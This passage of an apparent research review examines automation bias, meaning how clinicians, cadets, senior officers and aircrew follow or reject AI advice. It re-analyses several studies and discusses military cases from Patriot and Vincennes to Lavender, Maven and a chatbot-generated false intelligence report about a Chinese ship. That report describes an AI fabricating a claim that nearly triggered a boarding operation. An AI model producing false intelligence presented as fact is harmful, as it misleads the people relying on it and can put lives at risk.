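The dermatologists resisted most of the wrong advice, but they resisted the correct advice just as strongly. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 82 times and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times, so the AI improved their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

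More experienced dermatologists trusted the system less and so relied on it less, although this effect was very small. The group was already rejecting nine out of ten corrections, so extra scepticism was of little benefit. Küper concludes that experienced doctors need encouragement to reconsider their first decisions, while less experienced doctors who readily trust technology need help spotting the AI's errors.

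Other dermatologists have been easier to mislead. Maron (2020) found that when dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time. That is only about four of ten such cases per doctor, so the estimate is rough, but even the lower end of its confidence interval (23% to 56%) is above the 14% in Küper's study. Specialist training evidently doesn't by itself determine how often doctors accept wrong advice, which may also depend on the system, the images and the way the advice appears on the screen. Maron's dermatologists still gained far more from the AI than Küper's did. Their greater openness to advice corrected more answers than it spoiled, and their average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%.

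Familiarity with the task may matter as much as expertise. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* offers some support for this. Of the studies it lists as finding automation bias, five recruited online workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more recruited people with medical training but gave them an unfamiliar job, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The remaining three, in which experts did realistic work from their own field, found much weaker evidence of bias, which is consistent with the four studies of experts that found none.

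This count covers a few very different studies, and the groups of five, two and three add up to ten, while the survey reports that nine found bias. The pattern is also hard to check more widely, because only 12 of the 41 papers reviewed tested the experts their systems were meant for, and most studies that measured knowledge asked participants to rate their own.

The two studies of medically trained people doing unfamiliar work are the most interesting for employers. They suggest that expertise protects people only on tasks that require it or that they take seriously. A radiologist who has read chest scans for 30 years may be hard to mislead about one, but if the hospital moves her to a system that sorts patient records, her age and job title won't predict how many of its errors she will catch. Armed forces have the same problem because they rotate officers through new posts. A West Point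 replication of the aircraft experiment and a French comparison of novices with experts are relevant to this problem.

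## Do military training and seniority change how officers treat AI advice?

Cadets training to become US Army officers at West Point followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. Their training may be the reason, but the two groups also differed in skill at the task, nationality and the year they took part. The evidence on seniority is weaker, because most studies of senior officers recorded their opinions of AI without giving them AI advice to follow or reject.

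### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft-identification task from the nine-country experiment to 236 cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the original 2022 experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The average age was 23 for the cadets and 22 for the civilians.

As before, participants answered, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random. The main comparison covers only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide.

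Kahn and colleagues saw reasons to expect either result. Officers who expect to fight at high speed might hand decisions to a machine to save time, and many may know too little about AI to recognise its risks. But cadets study military technology whatever their main subject, and they have good reason to learn its limits because they may have to use it in combat.

Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. The groups were almost the same on "algorithm aversion", defined as failing to follow correct advice (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians). The researchers conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice, but this depends on which trials the percentages include.

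### Recounting the trials

These trials probably include every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the advice was correct or the participant already agreed with it. The paper describes them as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but there seem to be too many for that. Each participant had five easy rounds, and the adviser was an AI in four of the nine possible versions of a round. That makes about 524 easy rounds with AI advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians, close to the 516 and 1,592 trials the paper reports.

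If so, about half of these trials contained no wrong advice, so the published rates understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. The table shows the rates recalculated assuming that the AI was wrong in exactly half of the trials.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all trials (published) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
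| As a share of trials with wrong advice (estimated) | 8% | 18% |
| Counted as "aversion" | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all trials (published) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of trials with correct advice (estimated) | 89% | 90% |

The researchers' regression supports this reading. It covers 870 easy rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex. It estimates that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%), almost the same as the recalculated figures. The gap between the groups is therefore about ten percentage points instead of five. But each cadet had only about one easy round in which the AI was wrong, so the cadets' rate is based on just 20 mistakes.

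A more serious problem is that the aversion figure almost certainly includes many cadets who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed with them. People can reject a correction only if their first answer was wrong. If the cadets had really rejected correct advice 229 times in about 258 opportunities, their first answers would have been wrong at least 89% of the time, yet they were right 77% of the time in the practice rounds.

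It is hard to say how often the cadets rejected corrections they needed. Subtracting 229 from 258 leaves about 29 cases in which they switched to the right answer, and the same calculation gives about 78 for the civilians. If people's first answers were as accurate as they had been in practice, the cadets rejected about half of the corrections they needed and the civilians about 80%. But if the time limit cut the cadets' accuracy to 60%, they rejected nearly three-quarters. A slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would also change these estimates. The published percentages are therefore no evidence that the two groups were equally averse to AI, and the estimates here are too uncertain to show a difference.

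### How cadets responded to claims about testing

As in the original experiment, the researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in training. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The description made almost no difference to the civilians (11.7% and 11.4%). Neither group treated AI and human advisers very differently.

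These rates come from the paper's discussion of switching. Its summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Cadets switched less often than civilians in both sets of figures.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. It is sensible to give more weight to a system that has been tested more, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. The cadets showed that they take claims about testing seriously, but they didn't show that they could tell whether the claims are true. If a manufacturer exaggerated how thoroughly it had tested a system, people who respond to such claims would be easier to mislead than people who ignore them.

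Cadets and civilians had nearly identical overall scores for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they answered particular questions differently. Cadets were more likely than civilians both to find AI exciting and to call it dangerous. Civilians who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans on balance outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

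### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues say that the cadets' training "appears" to help, but that they can't prove it. They did not train anyone or compare cadets before and after a course. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nonetheless credits the training in its headline. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

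Other mistakes in the article make the result sound more relevant to current AI than it is. The article describes the error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", although the experiment had no chatbot. It also reports that 87.7% of cadets saw beneficial uses for AI, but that figure is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI. The academy made humans and machines its theme for the 2024–25 academic year, and the cadets scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on knowledge of AI. But the regression provided no evidence that this knowledge protected them from mistakes. When it controlled for whether a person was a cadet, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice.

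The Dunning-Kruger explanation that Horowitz and Kahn proposed for the original experiment doesn't clearly fit either. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets' greater knowledge places them further along the curve, towards good calibration. But the cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, and in the original experiment's full statistical model the curve peaks at about 0.42. By that estimate, the cadets should have been among the people most inclined to switch. The researchers calculated the index differently in the new study, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the curve is still a weak basis for crediting the cadets' education.

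Skill at identifying aircraft could explain more. The cadets got 77% of the practice images right and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who can tell the aircraft apart can see when the AI is wrong, but someone who is guessing has no particular reason to prefer their own answer. Because the AI was right only about half the time, a person with the cadets' practice accuracy would do best by ignoring it, while a typical civilian would lose very little accuracy by following it.

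The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice images measure skill too roughly for this to remove the whole difference between the groups.

The three years between the surveys are another possible explanation. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI changed little between 2022 and 2025. But they also say that some of the cadets' higher AI scores are "undoubtedly" due to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. By 2025, many civilians had also seen chatbots give confident wrong answers, so a civilian group tested then might have been warier than the one in the study.

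The civilians came from nine countries, and the regression doesn't adjust for country. The cadets had also passed West Point's selective admissions process, so they might have done better than average even before their first class. The researchers asked for volunteers among 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. Only 45% completed the survey, and they may have been more interested in AI or more conscientious than the rest.

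West Point could test its teaching directly by randomly assigning half of a class to take an AI course before the experiment and the other half after it. To have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 8% and 18%, the researchers would need about 175 wrong recommendations in each half. A class of 529 could provide them if most cadets took part.

All of the participants were between 18 and 26, so the study can't show whether age matters. But its results show that people of similar age can differ considerably in how often they follow wrong advice.

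### What senior officers say

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges how much they would trust various military uses of AI. Both colleges teach experienced officers late in their careers, some of whom will become generals and admirals. Lushenko published the full results in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier account, reports nearly 100 usable responses and says that they don't represent the US military as a whole.

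Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a description at once to measure how much each one affects people's answers. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a major war. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much humans controlled it and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

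Officers' average trust in AI was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest. Officers also trusted AI more when international rules governed it and less when it was used for strikes, especially if no human was in control.

These are reasonable distinctions, but they reveal little about how the same officers would treat advice, because none of them saw a recommendation that might be wrong. An officer might distrust an autonomous weapon and still accept a computer's list of targets without checking it. Lushenko also presents the study as evidence about strategic decisions, yet the descriptions covered technologies for tasks such as strikes, protecting troops and collecting intelligence.

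Trust differed between ranks only "to a limited degree", which Lushenko takes as a sign of a strong shared professional culture. The officers may instead have been too alike for the study to detect an effect of rank. Most were between 36 and 55 and had served for many years. With fewer than 100 officers, the study would probably have missed a moderate difference between, say, majors and colonels. It included no lieutenants, so it couldn't compare them with either group.

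Lushenko chose these officers partly because he expected them to be hard to convince. In his earlier account, he writes that they are older, "which suggests they may inherently distrust" AI. In the later article, he suggests that organisational culture may also make senior officers sceptical. He made both assumptions when designing the study, and the ratings don't support them well. Average trust across the platforms was about 0.65, or about 3.6 out of 5 on the original scale, which is above the midpoint.

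In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted the AI technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to use less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to a mission's success.

Lushenko describes this as a difference between generations, but the officers had also served for decades, and some had probably been responsible for other people's lives in combat. A 20-year-old who has never led a unit may give less thought to misidentified targets, and could become more cautious after leading one. If so, the difference is due to experience, and the next generation of cadets will start out with the same attitude as this one.

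This finding and the one from West Point, where cadets were warier than other people their age, may both be right. The West Point study compared cadets with civilians and recorded whether they followed advice, while this one compared cadets with senior officers and measured how much trust they expressed. Young officers could be less easily misled than civilians and still express more trust in AI than their commanders do.

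Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow published another study of cadets' attitudes in 2024. Kahn and colleagues cite it, along with a related study by Lushenko, as evidence that military personnel can trust AI in theory and still hold conservative views about how the armed forces should use and supervise it. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discussed whether cadets count as "digital natives". Lushenko said that their research suggested cadets might be "digital immigrants" as much as natives, and that training could increase cadets' trust in AI that directs soldiers.

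Sparrow warned against deferring to young people just because they grew up with digital technology. They might understand it better than their elders, or they might be so used to it that they no longer notice its faults. A survey of trust can't show which is true, because whichever age group reports more trust could be wrong.

### Student pilots and fighter crews

A French experiment came closer to measuring decisions. *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 student military pilots, aged 20 to 28, with 37 fighter pilots and navigators, aged 29 to 46. The older group had flown real missions supporting ground troops. All participants were men.

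In each of 64 trials, participants had five seconds to choose between two satellite images of different possible targets. One image came from an AI-equipped drone and the other from a joint terminal attack controller, a soldier who guides aircraft to targets from the ground. Each source was labelled 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% reliable. The researchers had designed the pairs so that neither image looked more likely than the other, which left the source and its reliability as the main reasons to choose.

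The researchers expected the older, more experienced men to favour the AI, because some earlier studies had found more automation bias among such people. The table shows how often each group chose the human controller instead.

| Which source was labelled more reliable? | Student pilots chose the human | Experienced aircrew chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human | 76% | 89% |
| Neither | 60% | 71% |
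| The AI | 37% | 28% |

When the two sources were equally reliable, the experienced men chose the human more often than the students did, contrary to the prediction. Marchand and colleagues write in their abstract that experts have the stronger preference for human help. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the experiment is only weak evidence for that claim.

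When one source was labelled more reliable than the other, the experienced men chose it more often than the students did. This overall difference was statistically significant, and it was clearest when the human was the more reliable source. When the AI was more reliable, the experienced men also chose it more often than the students did (72% versus 63% of the time), although that difference could easily be due to chance. A general distrust of AI among older officers would have made them less likely than the students to choose it.

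Both groups favoured the human somewhat. The experienced men ignored a more reliable AI in 28% of trials but a more reliable human in only 11%. For the students, the figures were 37% and 24%. This may be because a soldier on the ground is a familiar part of these missions, while the autonomous drone was part of an imagined future air force. A pilot who has relied on ground controllers for years has reasons unrelated to age for choosing one.

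The experiment can't separate age from expertise, since every experienced participant was older than every student. Marchand and colleagues acknowledge that age, experience with automation or ground controllers, and knowledge of the mission's dangers could each explain the differences. The experiment also had no correct image, so it measured which source people preferred and how they used its label. The researchers conclude that automation bias was absent, but a participant who prefers a human adviser to an AI might still follow the AI's wrong advice when it is the only adviser available.

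### Experienced aviators at the controls

Kahn and colleagues told participants how thoroughly an adviser had been tested, and Marchand and colleagues gave them an exact figure for its reliability. A less direct test is to see whether experienced personnel adjust to a system's reliability as they use it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study of 17 qualified Army aviators. Sixteen were men, and on average the aviators were 39 years old and had about 2,200 hours of flying experience.

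The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring systems, answering radio messages, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, which was 70% reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90% reliable in the other two. When their performance dropped, the computer also suggested using the automation.

The aviators used the automation about equally often at both levels of reliability. Five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference, and the automation improved their scores in any case. But the result shows that flying experience doesn't guarantee people will quickly adjust how much they rely on a system to match its accuracy.

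The aviators' trust ratings didn't predict how much they used the automation, whether the researchers asked about automation in general before the experiment or about this system after each trial. Their use depended more on the kind of task. They chose to hand over resource management at least once in 59 of 68 trials, but radio communication in only 25. When their workload was high, they were also more likely to accept the computer's suggestion to use automation.

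Neither age nor flight hours predicted the aviators' scores. Ranes and colleagues don't report whether either one predicted use of the automation, and 17 people of similar age would be too few to settle the question. The researchers measured reliance as the proportion of time the automation was switched on, so their results can't show how often the aviators accepted its mistakes.

### Officers' views can change in two years

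Finnish surveys suggest that military opinion about AI can change quickly among people at the same career stage. Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025. The 134 respondents, 69% of those invited, were at a level officers typically reach after ten to fifteen years of service.

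One question was whether they could rely directly on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield. Many said in their comments that they could if the system had been tested thoroughly, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Others said they didn't trust such systems yet but might in future. Like Lushenko's officers, they wanted humans to remain involved, particularly in decisions to use lethal force. Some thought an AI could give orders to autonomous machines but not to people.

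Respondents also answered a question about whether the military should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring. In autumn 2025, their answers shifted noticeably towards wider use. Most now wanted the armed forces to use AI as widely as possible, often because they thought limits would give an advantage to adversaries who didn't follow them.

A period effect is a more plausible explanation for the change than ageing or year of birth, because war in Europe and rapid progress in AI could have changed the views of officers of every age. Ageing is unlikely to explain it because each class was at about the same career stage, and year of birth is unlikely to because the classes were only two years apart. The survey didn't follow the same officers over time, however, so part of the change could be due to differences between classes.

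People can change their opinions about where to use AI without changing how carefully they check its advice. But if military attitudes can shift this much in two years, Kahn and colleagues should have taken the three-year gap between the West Point cadets and their civilian comparison group more seriously.

### Is there a generational divide?

Writers on military AI often treat trust as a generational matter. *Increasing Trust in Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Contexts* (Tudorache, 2025) bases its framework for managing trust partly on generational shifts in technology adoption. Kahn and colleagues call cadets "AI natives". Marchand and colleagues assume that younger people have a more accurate idea of what AI can do because they encounter it more often.

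These studies give little support to the idea of a generational divide, though it is plausible. The largest measured difference in following wrong advice was between West Point cadets and young civilians, who belong to the same generation. In France, the older men used the reliability labels more consistently than the younger ones. Lushenko's comparison of cadets with senior officers is the best evidence of a divide, but it measured how much they said they would trust imaginary technologies.

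The effects of age are also unusually hard to isolate in armed forces. Officers usually start young and rise through the ranks in order, so a colonel is almost always older than a lieutenant and has served longer. The colonel also trained under an earlier syllabus, has more authority, and may have spent less time recently with the equipment that junior officers use every day. A simple comparison of the two can't show which of these differences affects how they treat advice.

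Some comparisons would help separate the effects of age, rank and experience. If a sergeant major and a lieutenant colonel are both 42, a difference in how they treat AI advice couldn't be due to age, although it could be due to their education or duties. Officers who joined the military late are older than others of the same rank and length of service, so comparing the two groups would help show the effect of age. Researchers could also compare officers of the same age and rank who have used a particular AI system with those who haven't. Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with sergeants, officers in other services, and people in the middle or later part of their careers.

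Such experiments would also need to reflect how promotion changes the job. A lieutenant may see an AI's recommendation on a screen, next to the image or sensor reading it came from, and be able to compare the two. A colonel may hear the recommendation in a briefing after a captain has accepted it, and may not be told how uncertain the system was, or even that an AI was involved.

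## What has happened when commanders followed or overruled automated systems?

Military crews have shot down friendly aircraft that an automated system had wrongly classified as enemies. One crew shot down an airliner even though its system was tracking the plane correctly. Newer cases involve AI that helps choose targets or analyse intelligence, and the public record rarely shows what the system recommended or how carefully anyone checked the recommendation.

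### Patriot crews in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis do nearly the same job. Each tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, helps identify threats and guides missiles to hit them. A crew can identify every target themselves, let the system pick out threats but decide themselves whether to fire, or let the system fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* because the Army tended to rely on the system and the Navy on its sailors' judgement.

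During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three people. In one case, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado also did not answer the electronic query that Patriot uses to recognise friendly aircraft. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

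The crews already had rules of engagement and airspace orders meant to prevent such mistakes. But Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and warned that crews would have very little time to decide after the system identified a ballistic missile. Speed makes sense against ballistic missiles, but the targets in these two cases were aircraft. Critics also faulted the training for relying on rote drills instead of teaching crews to use their judgement. Patriot also had a strong reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of crews who had learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

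The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It blamed a chain of human and technical failures and found that the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software did not suit the mission.

In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the target before launch. One researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues calls this automation bias. Another says that with poorly trained staff, a semi-automatic system is "de facto a fully automated system".

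The second description may be fairer to the crews. Jovchevski and colleagues call an error automation bias only if the operator had a realistic chance to check the machine's output. A crew with a minute to decide, a display that didn't suit the task and instructions to trust the machine may not have had that chance. The three deaths are clear evidence that the arrangement failed, but weaker evidence of what the operators were thinking.

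### USS Vincennes, 1988

Fifteen years earlier, in a disaster of the opposite kind, USS Vincennes, one of the Navy's first ships to carry Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board.

Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending and that it was a military plane, which made it look like an Iranian fighter beginning an attack. The crew had reason to expect an attack because the ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

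The Navy's investigation found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. It concluded that Aegis had worked properly and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort the data it showed them.

Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis identified the plane as civilian. But their own table of the system's functions gives "friend", "unknown" and "hostile" as examples of the identities it can assign, not "civilian". It is safer to say that the data fitted an airliner and that somebody still had to conclude the plane was one.

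The shootdown is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, although Kahn and colleagues present it as a case in which a bias against automation caused harm. The crew acted against correct data, but apparently they never took it in, so it would be misleading to say that they overruled the system. A frightened crew could have misread a simple altitude gauge in the same way, whatever they thought of computers.

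The captain was also in much the same position as a colonel who hears an AI's recommendation in a briefing. He was directing a battle at sea and depended on his crew for information about the aircraft. The ship's system had the correct altitude, but the report he received was wrong.

Navy procedures involve several qualified sailors in identifying a radar track, which gives them more chances both to catch a machine's mistake and to make their own. Kahn and colleagues support their account of the Navy's scepticism with a 1991 training manual, which warns that the identification equipment may be faulty. If an aircraft doesn't respond properly, the manual advises sending other aircraft to look. If there is no time for that, the crew is to assume that the contact is an enemy. Distrust of the equipment can lead to the more dangerous assumption. The manual appeared three years after the shootdown,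 so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned.

The contrast between Patriot and Aegis shows that an armed force can push its crews towards or away from relying on a machine's judgement, but it doesn't show which approach is safer. The two disasters happened in different wars against different threats, and both systems have worked well for decades. A rule that makes crews hesitate might save a friendly aircraft, but it might also let a real missile through.

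### Lavender in Gaza

A Patriot crew decides about an object already in the air, but AI can also suggest targets long before anybody fires, which in principle leaves time for a proper check.

The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas in Gaza. According to Keating's summary of the report in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (2026), soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices early in the war, despite evidence that up to 10% of these choices were wrong. The magazine's sources said officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing.

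The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described its software as a tool for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. No published inquiry has settled which account is right.

If the magazine's figures are correct, one officer could approve 1,000 names in less than six hours, and about 100 of them would be wrong. The number of mistakes is a poor standard here, even if approving every name might keep it low, because a wrong approval can kill people who are not lawful targets, whereas a wrongly rejected name can be reviewed again.

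The 10% figure is an estimate of how often Lavender was wrong. Nobody has published how many of the wrong names the officers rejected, so the extent of their over-reliance is unknown.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Keating puts the toll at more than 150.

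The building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall that separated them to between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had a website and was active on social media. Anyone who checked the target against recent public information would therefore have had a good chance of discovering that it was a school.

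US military investigators have said that American forces probably carried out the strike. The Pentagon had still not released their findings when witnesses discussed the case at a congressional hearing on 16 September.

AI's part in the strike is much less certain. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and help manage operations. Keating cites a Bloomberg report from late September that Maven had enabled a barrage against 1,000 targets on the first day, including the school. He writes that outdated data in the system probably caused the strike, and that Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

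That change suggests somebody saw a weakness in how Maven handled old intelligence, but it doesn't prove that Maven recommended the school. The software might have proposed the target, ranked it among others, or only displayed an entry that people had put on a list years earlier. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had been used to identify the school, and on 2 October Keating still described Maven's role as an open question. It is also unknown what the people who approved the strike saw, how long they had to decide, and whether any of them had doubts.

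These possibilities are different failures. If Maven presented the school as a military target and an officer ignored a recent photograph showing a playground, that would be automation bias. If the officer had only the same outdated record as Maven, nothing on the screen would have revealed the mistake. A second person, however alert, would also approve it unless they had a source that didn't depend on the old record, such as a new satellite image or the school's website.

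The pace of the strikes doesn't show whether people checked the targets either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can work at once, and planners may have prepared the targets in advance. Checking each target for an hour would take 1,000 hours, or about 125 people working one eight-hour shift. The Pentagon has not said whether anyone did such checks.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

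In another case from the same war, officials discovered the mistake in time. Lillis and Cohen reported the case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An intelligence report circulated across the US military in the spring with a false claim from a chatbot that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

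An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarizes CNN's story. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

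The military prepared to intercept the ship. Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026) gives the number of CNN sources for each detail. Four described the plan to intercept, two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

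Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. Keating notes that CNN's story doesn't explain how they discovered the error. An official may have been suspicious, or officials may routinely do a final review before any boarding. A routine review would probably catch the next false report too, while one official's suspicion might not.

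TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that there is no information about which checks the report passed before it reached the operation's planners, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and no official account has appeared.

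Keating calls the case an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. That may be right about the analyst, if the manifest or the intercepts contradicted the chatbot and the analyst could have checked them. It doesn't fit the officers who prepared to board the ship. They trusted a familiar kind of document and seem to have learned only at the last moment that AI was involved, so they can't have given its answer extra weight because it came from a machine. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it made a chatbot's guess look like finished intelligence work.

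The same thing could have happened without a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question their sources or pass on their doubts. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see where the information came from.

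CNN's sources also offered an explanation based on age. Several said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Ynetnews reports the claim more cautiously, saying veteran intelligence officials believe younger analysts "may" be more inclined to do so. These officials have presumably watched younger colleagues at work, so their opinion is some evidence, but they didn't measure the difference. The surveys and experiments on age don't show that young people consistently trust AI more. The accounts of the incident don't give the analyst's age, so the case doesn't support the claim.

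### Why cases can't show how common automation bias is

These cases became known because something went badly wrong or nearly did. The best-known case of a person correctly rejecting a machine's warning is famous for the same reason. In 1983, a Soviet computer system reported an apparent American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided not to alert his superiors because he believed, correctly, that it was a false alarm.

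| | People acted on the system's information | People acted against it |
|---|---|---|
| **System wrong** | Patriot, 2003: two friendly aircraft shot down | Petrov, 1983: false alarm not passed on |
| **System right** | Rarely reported | Vincennes, 1988: airliner shot down |

The table has the fewest examples of crews following a system that was right, though these cases are probably the most common. They usually lead to no inquiry and give journalists nothing to report. Routine corrections, such as an operator deleting a false track, are also hard to find because they get less attention than Petrov's decision did.

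Counting disasters doesn't show how often people accept wrong advice, because it leaves out the cases where they caught the error. Two armed forces could each have had five disasters after someone followed wrong advice. In the first, the systems gave 50 wrong recommendations and people caught 45, so they accepted 10%. In the second, the systems gave six and people caught one, so they accepted 83%. Newspapers would report five disasters in each force, although people in the second were about eight times as likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

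TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million US Defense Department personnel used one chatbot service, GenAI.mil, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. One false report that nearly caused a confrontation is alarming, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many other false answers people caught, how many they missed, and whether the analyst used GenAI.mil at all. One of CNN's sources said that AI had produced false information elsewhere in the intelligence community.

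An armed force could collect some of the missing data. At the September hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Those checks may be limited. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for a platform to manage its data. The department must report civilian casualties to Congress every year, but the law doesn't specifically require it to say whether AI contributed. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed adding that requirement, which would help show how often AI is involved in strikes that harm civilians.

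Even a complete record of operators' actions would not reveal their own tendency to trust automation, because they were following orders and procedures. A Patriot operator who left the system in automatic mode was doing what Army guidance recommended. The same person on an Aegis ship might have spent their shifts identifying tracks by hand. Experiments such as the studies of cadets and aircrew can give everyone the same instructions and compare their responses, but in a war the instructions differ between units.

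Knowing how a case turned out also makes it easy to see bias in it. After a disaster, investigators know which evidence was correct, so that evidence looks obvious. The Vincennes crew had the true altitude among many readings, reports and warnings, some of which pointed towards an attack. If the aircraft had been a fighter, people might now praise the captain for acting quickly.

This evidence is of little use for comparing older and younger operators. The accounts of the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* don't give the operators' ages, and the findings don't depend on them. For example, Patriot's displays were poorly suited to the mission whatever the crew's age. Several people also contributed to most of these decisions, such as the sailors who misreported an altitude and the captain who believed them, so there is often no single age to record. Even an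 inquiry that published everyone's age would cover only one crew in one incident, with no younger or older crew in the same situation for comparison.

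## Does requiring a human check make decisions safer?

A human check makes decisions safer only if the reviewer prevents more harm than they cause. Reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes, but they also sometimes overrule it when it is right. If the system is accurate, even a few wrong overrides in every hundred cases can outweigh the errors that reviewers catch. Rules on human oversight focus mostly on whether someone can overrule the system, and much less on how often they are right to.

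### What the rules require

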